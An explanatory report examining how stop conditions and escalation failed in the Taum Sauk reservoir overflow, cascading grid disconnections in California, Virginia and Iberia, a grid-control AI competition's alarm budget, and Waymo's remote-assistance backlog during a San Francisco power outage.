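Before the new instruments arrived, staff checked the water level on a gauge fixed to the wall. The gauge had sunk by about a foot, so when it showed 1,596 feet, the water was at 1,595. RIZZO points out that this error did no harm because the water was still two feet below the top of the wall, the distance that mattered and the one the designers intended.

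The new transducers showed the true elevation, but AmerenUE kept filling the reservoir to 1,596 feet. The water now came within a foot of the lowest point of the wall, which was half the previous margin, though nobody had decided to reduce it. The more accurate instruments had made the plant less safe because the limit was written as a height above sea level and nobody recalculated it.

Keeping the old margin would have reduced usable storage only slightly. Near the top, each foot of depth held about 55 acre-feet of water, or 1.3 percent of the reservoir's capacity.

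### Changes to the emergency stop

By February 2005, the control program required both probes to be wet for 60 seconds before it stopped the pumps. FERC attributes the delay to false trips, apparently caused by waves, but found no document explaining why staff chose 60 seconds. With both pumps running, the water rose about an inch and a half in that minute.

Requiring both probes to detect water before the pumps stopped weakened the protection more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each probe has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to detect water, independently of the other. If either probe can stop the pumps, the protection fails only when both probes fail, or one time in 10,000. If both have to detect water, the protection fails when at least one probe fails, or about one time in 50.

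A third probe would have allowed a better compromise. If stopping the pumps requires signals from any two of three probes, a single false signal has no effect, and the protection fails about one time in 3,400. A shorter delay would also have helped. Siemens lists two false signals from the upper probe in autumn 2005, when the water was far below it. They lasted one second and nine seconds, so the ten-second delay that FERC discusses would have filtered out both.

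Staff also raised the probes to about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest point of the wall. Hendron and colleagues could not establish when they did this, but an internal e-mail suggests the aim was to prevent "nuisance trips" from waves. Both probes were still below the top of the wall beside them, which stood at about 1,598 feet. The lowest section was elsewhere on the ring, and no mark near the probes showed its height.

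In September 2005, a programmer introduced another fault by mistyping a signal's name, so the probes could no longer stop one of the two pumps. This made no difference on the day of the overflow, because that pump had already stopped. AmerenUE had tested the probes successfully in 2004, and repeating the test would have exposed the mistake. But the plant had no formal procedure for testing program changes, so the person who made a change decided how much to test it.

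### Transducers that rose with their pipe

The transducers hung on cables inside a plastic pipe that ran down the reservoir's sloping side. To avoid puncturing the new liner, the designers attached the pipe to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope, instead of bolting it to the concrete. RIZZO found that the threaded connectors had no locking nuts, and concluded that vibration from moving water gradually unscrewed the connectors.

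As the connectors failed, the pipe bowed sideways. The transducers' cables had a fixed length, so the longer, curved path pulled the transducers up the slope. A transducer that rises by a foot has a foot less water above it and reads a foot too low. All three hung in the same pipe, so they rose together, and averaging their readings could not correct this common-cause failure.

The first obvious warning came on September 25, 2005, when winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. The water washed out ruts up to a foot deep, and AmerenUE used 79 tons of gravel to repair them. Two days later, on a calm morning, staff climbed onto a vehicle to look over the wall and found the water four inches from the top. One transducer disagreed with the other two, so they excluded it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

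Staff then noticed that the probes had not reacted. One of them wrote in an e-mail that the lower probe, seven inches below the top of the wall, should have been wet when the water was four inches below the top. But the two distances came from different sections of the wall. If the four inches were measured at the lowest section, the water was at about 1,596.7 feet, about eight inches below the probe. If staff had worked out why the probe was dry, they would have found that it was too high to prevent an overflow. The writer of the e-mail offered to lower the probes, but nobody did.

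### Automatic filling with a known fault

In early October, staff saw that the pipe had bowed by about three feet and realized that the transducers were reading low. They lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. Engineers had designed a stronger mounting by October 25. Installing it required a diver and a low water level, and AmerenUE scheduled the work for spring 2006. Meanwhile, the pumps kept filling the reservoir automatically, and staff checked the level by eye only once a week. The company did not report the waves or the loose pipe to FERC.

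The new stop was three feet below the lowest point of the wall, so, ignoring waves, it could tolerate a reading up to three feet too low. That would have been a reasonable correction for a fixed error, but the pipe was still moving, and nobody knew how far it could go.

A pressure gauge at the power station, at the other end of the tunnel, gave a second measurement of the level when the pumps and turbines were still. Siemens found that the transducers read 0.7 feet higher than this gauge on the afternoon of December 1 and 2.2 feet lower by the next morning. On the morning of December 13, pumping happened to end early, when the transducers read 1,591.7 feet and the gauge showed 1,595.9, so the transducers were about 4.2 feet too low. If the last pump had continued to its automatic stop, the reservoir would have overflowed a day earlier than it did.

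### The morning of December 14

At about 4:40 a.m. on December 14, the automatic stop shut down the first pump. At 5:15, an operator shut down the second by hand, on instructions to stop just short of the automatic limit. The transducers then showed 1,593.7 feet.

| Level on December 14, 2005 | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Highest transducer reading | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
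| Emergency probes as installed in 2004 | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Emergency probes as found after the failure | 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 |
| Estimates of the true peak level | 1,597.4 to 1,597.9 |

The automatic stop for the last pump did not trigger because the reading never reached 1,594 feet. The true level was about four feet above the reading, and water was already running over the wall. The water may have touched the lower probe, but the program would stop the pump only if both probes signaled contact. The upper probe recorded none, so the water probably stayed just below it. Both probes would have been under water well before the overflow began if they had been at their 2004 positions.

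FERC estimates that water ran over the wall for about 20 minutes, while Siemens estimates about 10. The water washed away the rock beneath the wall and opened a gap some 700 feet wide. About 4,350 acre-feet of water (5.4 million cubic metres) poured out within about 25 minutes. The flood caught motorists on a highway, wrecked a state park and destroyed the park superintendent's home. It swept away the superintendent, his wife and their three children. All five survived, but the children needed hospital treatment. In 2006 AmerenUE agreed to pay $15 million to settle the federal case, and in 2007 it reached a settlement with Missouri worth about $180 million.

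### Four causes and how much each mattered

The low reading disabled the normal stop, and raising the probes disabled the emergency stop. RIZZO concludes that the normal stop would have prevented the overflow if the pipe supports had held, and that the dam would probably have survived if the probes had stayed where they were designed to be.

The settled wall mattered less by itself. If AmerenUE had restored the two-foot margin in 2004 by setting the normal stop at 1,595 feet, and had then lowered that stop by two feet in October, the last pump would have stopped at a reading of 1,593 feet, with the true level at about 1,597. The water would have been roughly level with the lowest point of the wall, possibly just over it.

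The most avoidable cause was probably that AmerenUE kept filling the reservoir automatically despite a known fault. By October, staff knew that the measurement was wrong and that the reservoir had no spillway. Reaching a safe state only required leaving the pumps off. The company could have suspended automatic filling, or filled the reservoir much less until the repair. RIZZO suspects that the company saw no urgent danger because it was relying on the probes.

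The investigators largely agree about the sequence of events but emphasise different causes. FERC emphasises the control program, and its staff calculate that if the lower probe alone had triggered a shutdown after ten seconds, the pump would have stopped in time to avoid the last 3.6 inches of the rise. Hendron and colleagues put more weight on the height of the probes. At one of their estimates of the peak, 1,597.4 feet, the water would barely have wetted the lower probe. The height seems the stronger explanation, because even a perfect program would have received its first signal only after the overflow had started.

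RIZZO calls instrument failure the primary contributing cause and human error the secondary one. This ranking favours the owner, which paid for the study, and is hard to reconcile with RIZZO's own evidence that people moved the probes and kept the pumps running after they had found the loose pipe. But RIZZO also criticises the owner's organisation. One superintendent was responsible for both running the plant and keeping the dam safe, and the staff who inspected the reservoir had not been told that it needed two feet of margin.

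### Cross-checks that could have caught the error

The simplest check would have compared pumping time with the change in level. With both pumps running, the reservoir normally rose a foot every six to eight minutes. On December 11, three days before the failure, the reading rose only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes, when FERC would have expected nearly three feet. It then jumped 1.4 feet in one minute. On the night of December 13, it again rose much too slowly. The control system calculated and displayed the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible value.

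Waves disturb individual readings, so FERC averaged them over 20 minutes. An alarm triggered by any rise less than half the expected amount would have gone off on December 11, but not in response to ordinary variation.

The gauge at the power station provided another independent measurement. It could not stop a fill in progress, because moving water disturbed its reading, but it could have prevented the next one from starting. Siemens found it steadier than the transducers, while Hendron and colleagues considered it less accurate because it covered a much wider range of pressures. The difference between the gauge and transducer readings also drifted with the seasons, so a fixed tolerance would not have worked well, but a sudden change of almost three feet overnight was still a clear sign of trouble.

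The plant could also have tracked how much water it pumped. FERC later used the starting level from the power station gauge and the pumps' operating records to calculate that the water reached the lowest point of the wall at 4:55 a.m., 20 minutes before the last pump stopped. This method is fairly rough. When AmerenUE estimated the pumped volume from the fall in the lower reservoir instead, the daily results differed by up to 114 acre-feet, or two feet of water at the top. A nightly limit on pumped volume would therefore have needed a margin of about two feet, but it would not have depended on either set of instruments in the upper reservoir.

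### What applies to learned controllers

A learned controller running the same pumps would have received the same false reading and, if its reward favoured a full reservoir, would also have filled the reservoir to the limit. Its safety envelope would also have gone out of date when the wall sank and the instruments changed. Someone therefore has to review the limits after every change to the plant, even if the controller has not changed.

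A learned optimiser could increase the pressure to weaken a stop condition, because it may run the system close to the limits, where false trips are most common. The Taum Sauk overflow suggests leaving a real gap between the normal limit and the emergency stop, and requiring an independent review before the people who find the trips inconvenient can move the stop.

A machine learning model trained on past pumping could also provide a cross-check. It could predict how fast the level should rise, and a large gap between prediction and reading could serve as a stop condition. Engineers would have to be careful about retraining it, because a model retrained daily, like the cooling networks in the Google and Trane trials, might gradually have come to predict the drifting readings.

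The program at Taum Sauk followed fixed rules, so the case provides no evidence about how often learned controllers choose bad actions. The fixed rules also made the failure easier to investigate, because engineers could read the program and find the mistyped name and the exact condition that required both probes. A neural network has no such lines to read, so investigators would depend more on recorded inputs and commands, and on tests that replay them.

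## Protective disconnections that spread across power grids

At Taum Sauk, the stop conditions of a single plant failed to act. Power grids also face the opposite problem, in which many protective devices act as their owners set them but their combined effect endangers the grid. This has happened with solar plants in California, data centres in Virginia and power plants in Spain.

### What a grid has to hold steady

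A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A surplus speeds up the large spinning generators, which raises the frequency above its normal value (60 Hz in North America, 50 Hz in Europe). A shortage slows them and lowers the frequency. Voltage also has to stay close to its normal value, but it varies from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise when flows drop.

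Short circuits, which engineers call faults, are routine. Relays normally detect a fault and disconnect the damaged line within about a tenth of a second, but until then the voltage dips over a wide area. A device *rides through* the disturbance if it stays connected and then carries on as before. Ride-through requirements specify how large a deviation a device must tolerate, and for how long, before its stop condition may disconnect it.

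### The Blue Cut Fire, 2016

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of transmission lines in Southern California and caused a series of faults. After one of them, on a 500-kilovolt (kV) line, about 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar generation stopped, although no solar plant had lost its connection to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the event in NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The investigators gathered data from 26 large solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). (An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid.)

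Some of the inverters had a stop condition that triggered without delay when frequency fell below 57 Hz. An inverter calculates frequency from the shape of the voltage wave, which the fault briefly distorted, so these inverters registered a frequency below 57 Hz while the grid's actual frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains that other inverters had correct readings but stopped because their owners or manufacturers had configured them to do so whenever the voltage left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal.

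Each inverter measured only the voltage at its own terminals, and so briefly that a distorted wave looked like a low-frequency one. A slightly longer measurement would have distinguished the two. The momentum of a large grid's generators prevents its frequency from falling by 3 Hz in a few hundredths of a second, so a reading that shows such a drop is almost certainly wrong.

Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems* reports that NERC concluded such inverters were "susceptible to erroneous tripping" and that their manufacturers recommended changes to the settings. The main change was a delay before an inverter disconnects for low frequency. NERC also alerted the industry, but the problem continued. NERC later documented a widespread loss of solar generation in southwest Utah on April 10, 2023, and warned again about plants that drop out during faults the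 grid has cleared normally.

### Data centres in northern Virginia, 2024 and 2026

On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Many faults disappear once the line is dead, so automatic equipment reconnects it after a short pause. Because this fault remained, each reconnection caused another dip in voltage, with six in all over 82 seconds.

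Data centres have batteries that power the servers through a voltage dip, and generators for longer interruptions. At many of the sites, the control logic counted dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. NERC (2025), in a presentation on the event, calls this design "3 strikes you're out". The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which its operators had not anticipated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, covers the event.

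The counting logic could not distinguish a failing supply, which justifies switching to backup, from repeated attempts to restore one line. It also had no information about other data centres. Because the data centres all counted the same dips, many reached a count of three at the same moment.

A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency, because generation now exceeds demand, and the voltage, because less power flows through the lines. NS Energy notes that planners have traditionally prepared the grid for large losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale. The 2024 event did no serious harm. But as Power Magazine points out, the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log, so to its owner the backup system appears to have worked.

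A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. The second disconnection matters more than the event's record size because it was a response to the first disconnection as well as the original fault.

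On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger event, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads, including data centres. The first phase is due by the end of 2026, but PJM expects the ride-through requirements only in 2027. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cryptocurrency mines, whose demand drops similarly when the voltage dips.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

On 28 April 2025, disconnections in Spain led to more disconnections until the whole grid collapsed. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises their findings.

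In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the European grid twice began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, which means that their reactive power was always the same fraction of their output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 0.2 units for each unit of output:

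$$Q = P \tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.2\,P$$

At 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. At their power factor, this cut the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) when the grid needed more absorption, and the voltage rose and the disconnections began.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with the wind and solar plants behind it | 355 MW |
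| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects | |

The plants near Granada were absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power when they disconnected, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), later revised to use the panel's final report. Without that absorption, the voltage rose at other plants, and their relays disconnected them too.

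People had no time to intervene. Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when oscillations lowered the voltage. The scale that Europe uses to classify grid incidents records a high-voltage violation in Spain only after more than 30 seconds, but the voltage exceeded 1.1 times normal for just 16 seconds before it collapsed, according to a chapter of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

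When frequency falls, relays cut off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. These relays, the last automatic defence, worked as designed in both countries. But cutting demand also lightens the load on the lines. According to Enlit World, the Spanish government's report found that this may have made matters worse by pushing the voltage even higher.

### Disconnections inside and outside the agreed limits

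Some of the plants that disconnected were following the rules. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while most of Europe, including Portugal, set the limit at 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore legally disconnect as soon as the voltage passed the grid's permitted maximum, even if this added to the collapse.

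Others disconnected too early. The panel found relays with thresholds below the required level, and relays that acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Some measured the voltage at a point away from the plant's connection to the grid. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

The transformer near Granada shows why it matters where voltage is measured. Just before the transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which was acceptable even by the stricter European standard. The voltage on its 220 kV side was further above normal because of the transformer's fixed ratio. A grid operator watching only the 400 kV side would have had no sign that a relay was about to disconnect the transformer.

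Albustami and Taha tested how much this missing information matters. They simulated 185 disturbances on four model grids and tried to prove in advance which ones could not cause further disconnections. Using measurements from each plant's side of the transformer, they could rule out further disconnections for 110 of the disturbances. An operator with measurements from the transmission side alone could not have ruled them out for any, because 98 percent of the plants might already have been too close to their thresholds.

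Small rooftop solar systems were even harder to account for. Many disconnected as the voltage rose, and neither the national nor the local grid operators could monitor them in real time.

In its non-binding recommendations, the panel asks Spain to keep its network within the usual European voltage range and renewable plants to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. It also recommends automatic control of the reactors, checks on every plant's protection settings, and a high-voltage ride-through requirement for small solar systems. One of the less expensive measures is to investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, which may expose a wrong setting long before it contributes to a blackout.

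### The dispute over cause

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the country's power companies blame each other. Red Eléctrica (2025) emphasised plants that disconnected incorrectly and plants that had not controlled voltage as the rules required. The Energy Institute reported that Aelec, the association of Spanish electricity companies, replied that the operator was responsible for providing enough voltage control.

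Simulations commissioned by the utilities Endesa and Iberdrola give the companies' case some quantitative support. Rouco (2026) presented them in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimating that at 12:30 the grid in the south could lose 1,268 MW of renewable generation before the voltage became uncontrollable. The Spanish government's committee put the first three disconnections at 1,635 MW in total. Rouco calculated that the mix of power stations used on April 30, with five gas-fired units running in Andalusia, would have raised the margin to 2,758 MW. Reversing the operator's switching of lines and reactors in the previous half hour would have raised it to 2,964 MW.

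The utilities paid for the study that produced these results and supplied data for it, and the study did not examine their own performance. ENTSO-E's panel found that some conventional generators had also failed to provide the reactive power expected of them. The panel, which included a representative of Red Eléctrica, did not name a single root cause or assign liability.

The two accounts are more compatible than the parties suggest. Incorrect settings help explain why the first plants disconnected when they did, and a narrow margin explains why losing them brought down the rest. Some relays will always be badly set, so a grid should be able to survive a few of them. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever sets the margin, which in Spain includes the regulator that allowed 435 kV.

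### Shared and staggered thresholds

How far disconnections spread depends heavily on the spacing of the thresholds that trigger them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 solar plants of 20 MW each connect to a 400 kV network. Each plant absorbs reactive power, so each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.1 kV. A disturbance then lifts the voltage to 436 kV.

If every plant has its threshold at 435 kV, all 100 disconnect at once. The grid loses 2,000 MW and the voltage reaches 446 kV.

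Now suppose the thresholds start at 435 kV and rise in steps of 0.2 kV, so that the last plant disconnects at about 455 kV. At 436 kV, six plants disconnect. That raises the voltage to 436.6 kV, which disconnects three more, then one more, then a last one. The sequence ends because the next threshold is above the new voltage.

| Thresholds | Plants that disconnect | Generation lost | Final voltage |
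|---|---|---|---|
| All at 435 kV | 100 | 2,000 MW | 446.0 kV |
| From 435 kV in steps of 0.2 kV | 11 | 220 MW | 437.1 kV |
| From 435 kV in steps of 0.08 kV | 100 | 2,000 MW | 446.0 kV |

Narrow staggering does not help, as the last row shows. Each disconnection raises the voltage by more than the gap to the next threshold, so the sequence runs through all the plants. For evenly spaced thresholds, let $k$ be the rise caused by one disconnection divided by the gap between thresholds. If $k$ is less than 1 and the disturbance itself disconnects $n_0$ plants, the total is roughly

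$$N \approx \frac{n_0}{1-k}$$

With steps of 0.2 kV, $k$ is 0.5, so the total is about twice the first six. If $k$ is 1 or more, nothing in this simple model stops the cascade.

Engineers can lower $k$ by widening the gaps or by reducing the effect of each disconnection. Albustami and Taha's simulations support the second approach. In the worst disturbances on three of their model grids, relays disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, the numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1. When the same disturbances were run with the overvoltage relays switched off, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the point at which a relay would have acted, so most of the disconnections were responses to other disconnections.

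Stopping a device affects the grid, and the effect depends on what the device was doing. Disconnecting customers corrects low frequency, but disconnecting a plant that absorbs reactive power makes high voltage worse. The 0.1 kV rise from disconnecting one 20 MW plant is too small to matter, so its owner can reasonably ignore it. If the owners of 100 such plants all make that judgement, their disconnections can together cause a blackout.

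Average failure rates don't reveal this danger. Suppose that each of 1,000 devices disconnects needlessly in 1 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, about 10 disconnect in a typical fault, and more than 30 almost never do. If they all run the same logic on the same signal, all 1,000 disconnect together in 1 percent of faults and none do in the rest. The average is 10 per fault in both cases, and testing a single device would not show which case applies. Identical settings are therefore a source of common-cause failure, even when the devices belong to many different owners.

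### What owners and grid operators each want

Device owners have good reasons for sensitive settings. Excess voltage can destroy an inverter's transistors very quickly, and a repair may leave a plant idle for weeks. A server's power supply can run for only a few hundredths of a second without input. Data-centre batteries last minutes, so waiting through repeated dips could leave too little charge to start the generators and transfer the load safely. Owners also pay for their own damaged equipment, while others bear most of the cost of a wider disturbance.

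Grid operators want devices to stay connected through any disturbance that the grid will clear. After the 2026 event, PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. He compared them with wind and solar plants, whose inverters once had similar settings. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

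Many of the settings in these events protected nothing, which narrows the conflict. Responding to a false frequency reading does not make an inverter safer. A data centre's batteries can usually carry the site through a voltage dip, so it does not need to leave the grid for hours. In such cases, a short delay or a better measurement has little downside for the owner.

A conflict remains where the grid needs a device to tolerate conditions that could damage the device. In the invented example, the last plant would have to withstand 455 kV, almost 14 percent above normal, and somebody would have to pay for stronger equipment. Starting the staggered disconnections below 435 kV would avoid that cost, but some plants would then disconnect at voltages that Spain allowed on an ordinary day. The ENTSO-E panel's remedy is probably better. It holds the grid's own limit at 420 kV and leaves a gap before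 any plant has to disconnect.

Staggered delays are a cheaper alternative, but the plants still disconnect if the voltage is too high when the delays run out. Even postponing disconnection would have been difficult in one of Albustami and Taha's simulations, because a sudden loss of demand pushed a plant past its threshold within 5 milliseconds, and the fastest voltage control needed 20 milliseconds to respond.

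### Fleets of identical controllers

The inverters, relays and data-centre switches in these events ran fixed logic, so the events are not evidence of how often learned controllers would act together. But learned controllers can also share thresholds. If a supplier installs one trained policy at a thousand sites, copies that receive similar readings will issue similar commands at about the same time. Their shared threshold would also be harder to find than a relay's, because nobody wrote it down as a setting.

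Many learned controllers can also reach their stop conditions at the same time. The cooling controller that Google and Trane tested handed control back to the building's old rules when no action passed its checks. Suppose that 1,000 buildings in one region used such a controller, each drawing 500 kW for cooling and saving 10 percent. An unusually hot afternoon, outside the range of the training data, could cause them all to return to their old rules within the same few minutes. Their combined demand would rise by about 50 MW when the grid had the least spare capacity, even though each handover would be correct for its own building. Spreading the handovers over half an hour would reduce the effect on the grid, but only buildings that could safely stay under the learned controller for that long could wait their turn.

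## Escalation to people in grid control and driverless taxis

The number of simultaneous handovers matters even more when automated systems hand over to people. Escalation lets a person apply knowledge that the software lacks, but the person needs time to understand the situation and can handle only a few requests at once. The rules of a grid-control competition for AI agents included both limits. A fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco ran into the same limits during a power cut.

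### A budget for the operator's attention

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, software agents operate a simulated electricity grid. The first lasted six weeks from May 2019, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a later round, which a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won without a background in power systems. Even so, the organisers envisaged such agents assisting human operators rather than taking full control of a grid.

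The 2021 competition therefore rewarded agents for warning an operator before failing. An agent failed as soon as any customers lost power. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Every five minutes, an agent could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power stations. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected, which could overload other lines and start a cascade. An opposing program also disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours.

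An agent could raise an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an *attention budget*, which held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day. An agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm. The budget stood in for the operator, since no person took part in the simulation.

An alarm counted if the agent raised it between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Any later, an operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier, the warning would not be specific enough. The ideal was 35 minutes. For a valid alarm raised $\tau$ minutes before the failure, the score was

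$$S = 100\,F\left(1 - \left(\frac{|35 - \tau|}{25}\right)^2\right)$$

where $F$ was 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but the scores they report fit the squared version.)

| Alarm raised before the failure | Score, right area | Score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
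| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |

The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. An agent that avoided failure got an alarm score of 100, and one that failed without a valid alarm got −200. False alarms did not directly lower the score, but they used up alarm budget that the agent might need before a real failure.

### How well the agents warned

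The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right area. Picking areas at random would have been right about three times, though nine cases are too few to prove much.

The winner's three missed warnings were all alarms raised about 10 minutes before the failure, too late to count. Such failures often happened right after the opposing program disconnected a high-voltage line. No alarm rule can give a person 30 minutes' notice of an event that unfolds in 10, so a grid needs an automatic response for these cases. The runner-up once raised its last alarm too early, 75 minutes before the failure, and had no budget for another.

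The winner used fewer alarms because it planned ahead. It searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overloaded line, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more quickly to overloads. It lacked the budget for an alarm 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an expert agent that simulated many remedies. The expert agent often fixed an overload after the rule had already used an alarm on it, and the remaining failures had more complex causes. When the rule also simulated the loss of further lines, successful warnings rose to 21 for the inactive agent and 13 for the expert agent.

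Improving a controller can therefore make its failures harder to predict, so engineers should retest its alarm rule after an upgrade, even if the rule worked well before.

The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the competition's leading alarm strategies as mostly simple, such as raising an alarm when the agent cannot solve an overload. Research has since widened to railways and air traffic. The European AI4REALNET project studies AI assistance for the operators of these networks and of power grids, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on work in all three fields. Trials with real operators are still needed to show whether a person with 35 minutes' warning would save the grid, since the competition cannot show this.

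### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn, but a car sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

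The precaution had some basis, because police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day. A car applying the four-way rule there would have followed the wrong instructions.

Waymo's remote workers advise the software but do not steer the cars. The company employed about 70 of them for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the outage, reports that the cars coped well at first. As the outage continued into the evening, they met more dark traffic signals and sent more requests to the remote workers. The workers took longer to answer, and cars stood at junctions while they waited.

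Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars stopped more than once, so some accounts are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. By Waymo's count, the cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out.

According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), one of the stops delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The backlog was a common-cause failure because it slowed both responses to the cars' requests and the hotline that firefighters used to get a car moved.

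Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo's explanation is the backlog of requests. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. This seems right, although the rule for when cars send requests was part of the problem. Each request was reasonable for the individual car, just as disconnecting from a power grid can be reasonable for an individual plant.

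### How a queue gets out of control

In a hypothetical example, 20 operators can each clear one request a minute, so they easily handle 10 requests a minute. During a power cut, the fleet sends 60 a minute, and the backlog grows by 40 every minute.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 20 minutes |
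| 30 minutes | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

If the surge ends after 10 minutes and requests fall back to 10 a minute, the operators need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog. Such a backlog does not show up in average figures. San Francisco's 1,593 stops average fewer than three a minute over 11 hours, but Waymo describes the requests as a concentrated spike.

Waiting cars can also cause new requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to untangle if remote staff treat each car as independent. Suppose every ten waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. Once more than 100 cars are waiting, the extra requests plus the ordinary 10 a minute exceed the 20 a minute that operators can clear. The queue then keeps growing even after the traffic signals come back. At the surge rate, the queue passes 100 cars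 in under two and a half minutes.

A fleet therefore has its own recoverable set, and its managers have to cut the number of requests before the queue leaves that set. They could suspend the service or keep cars out of the affected area. Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to park, but only later in the evening. Its protocol let passengers finish their trips.

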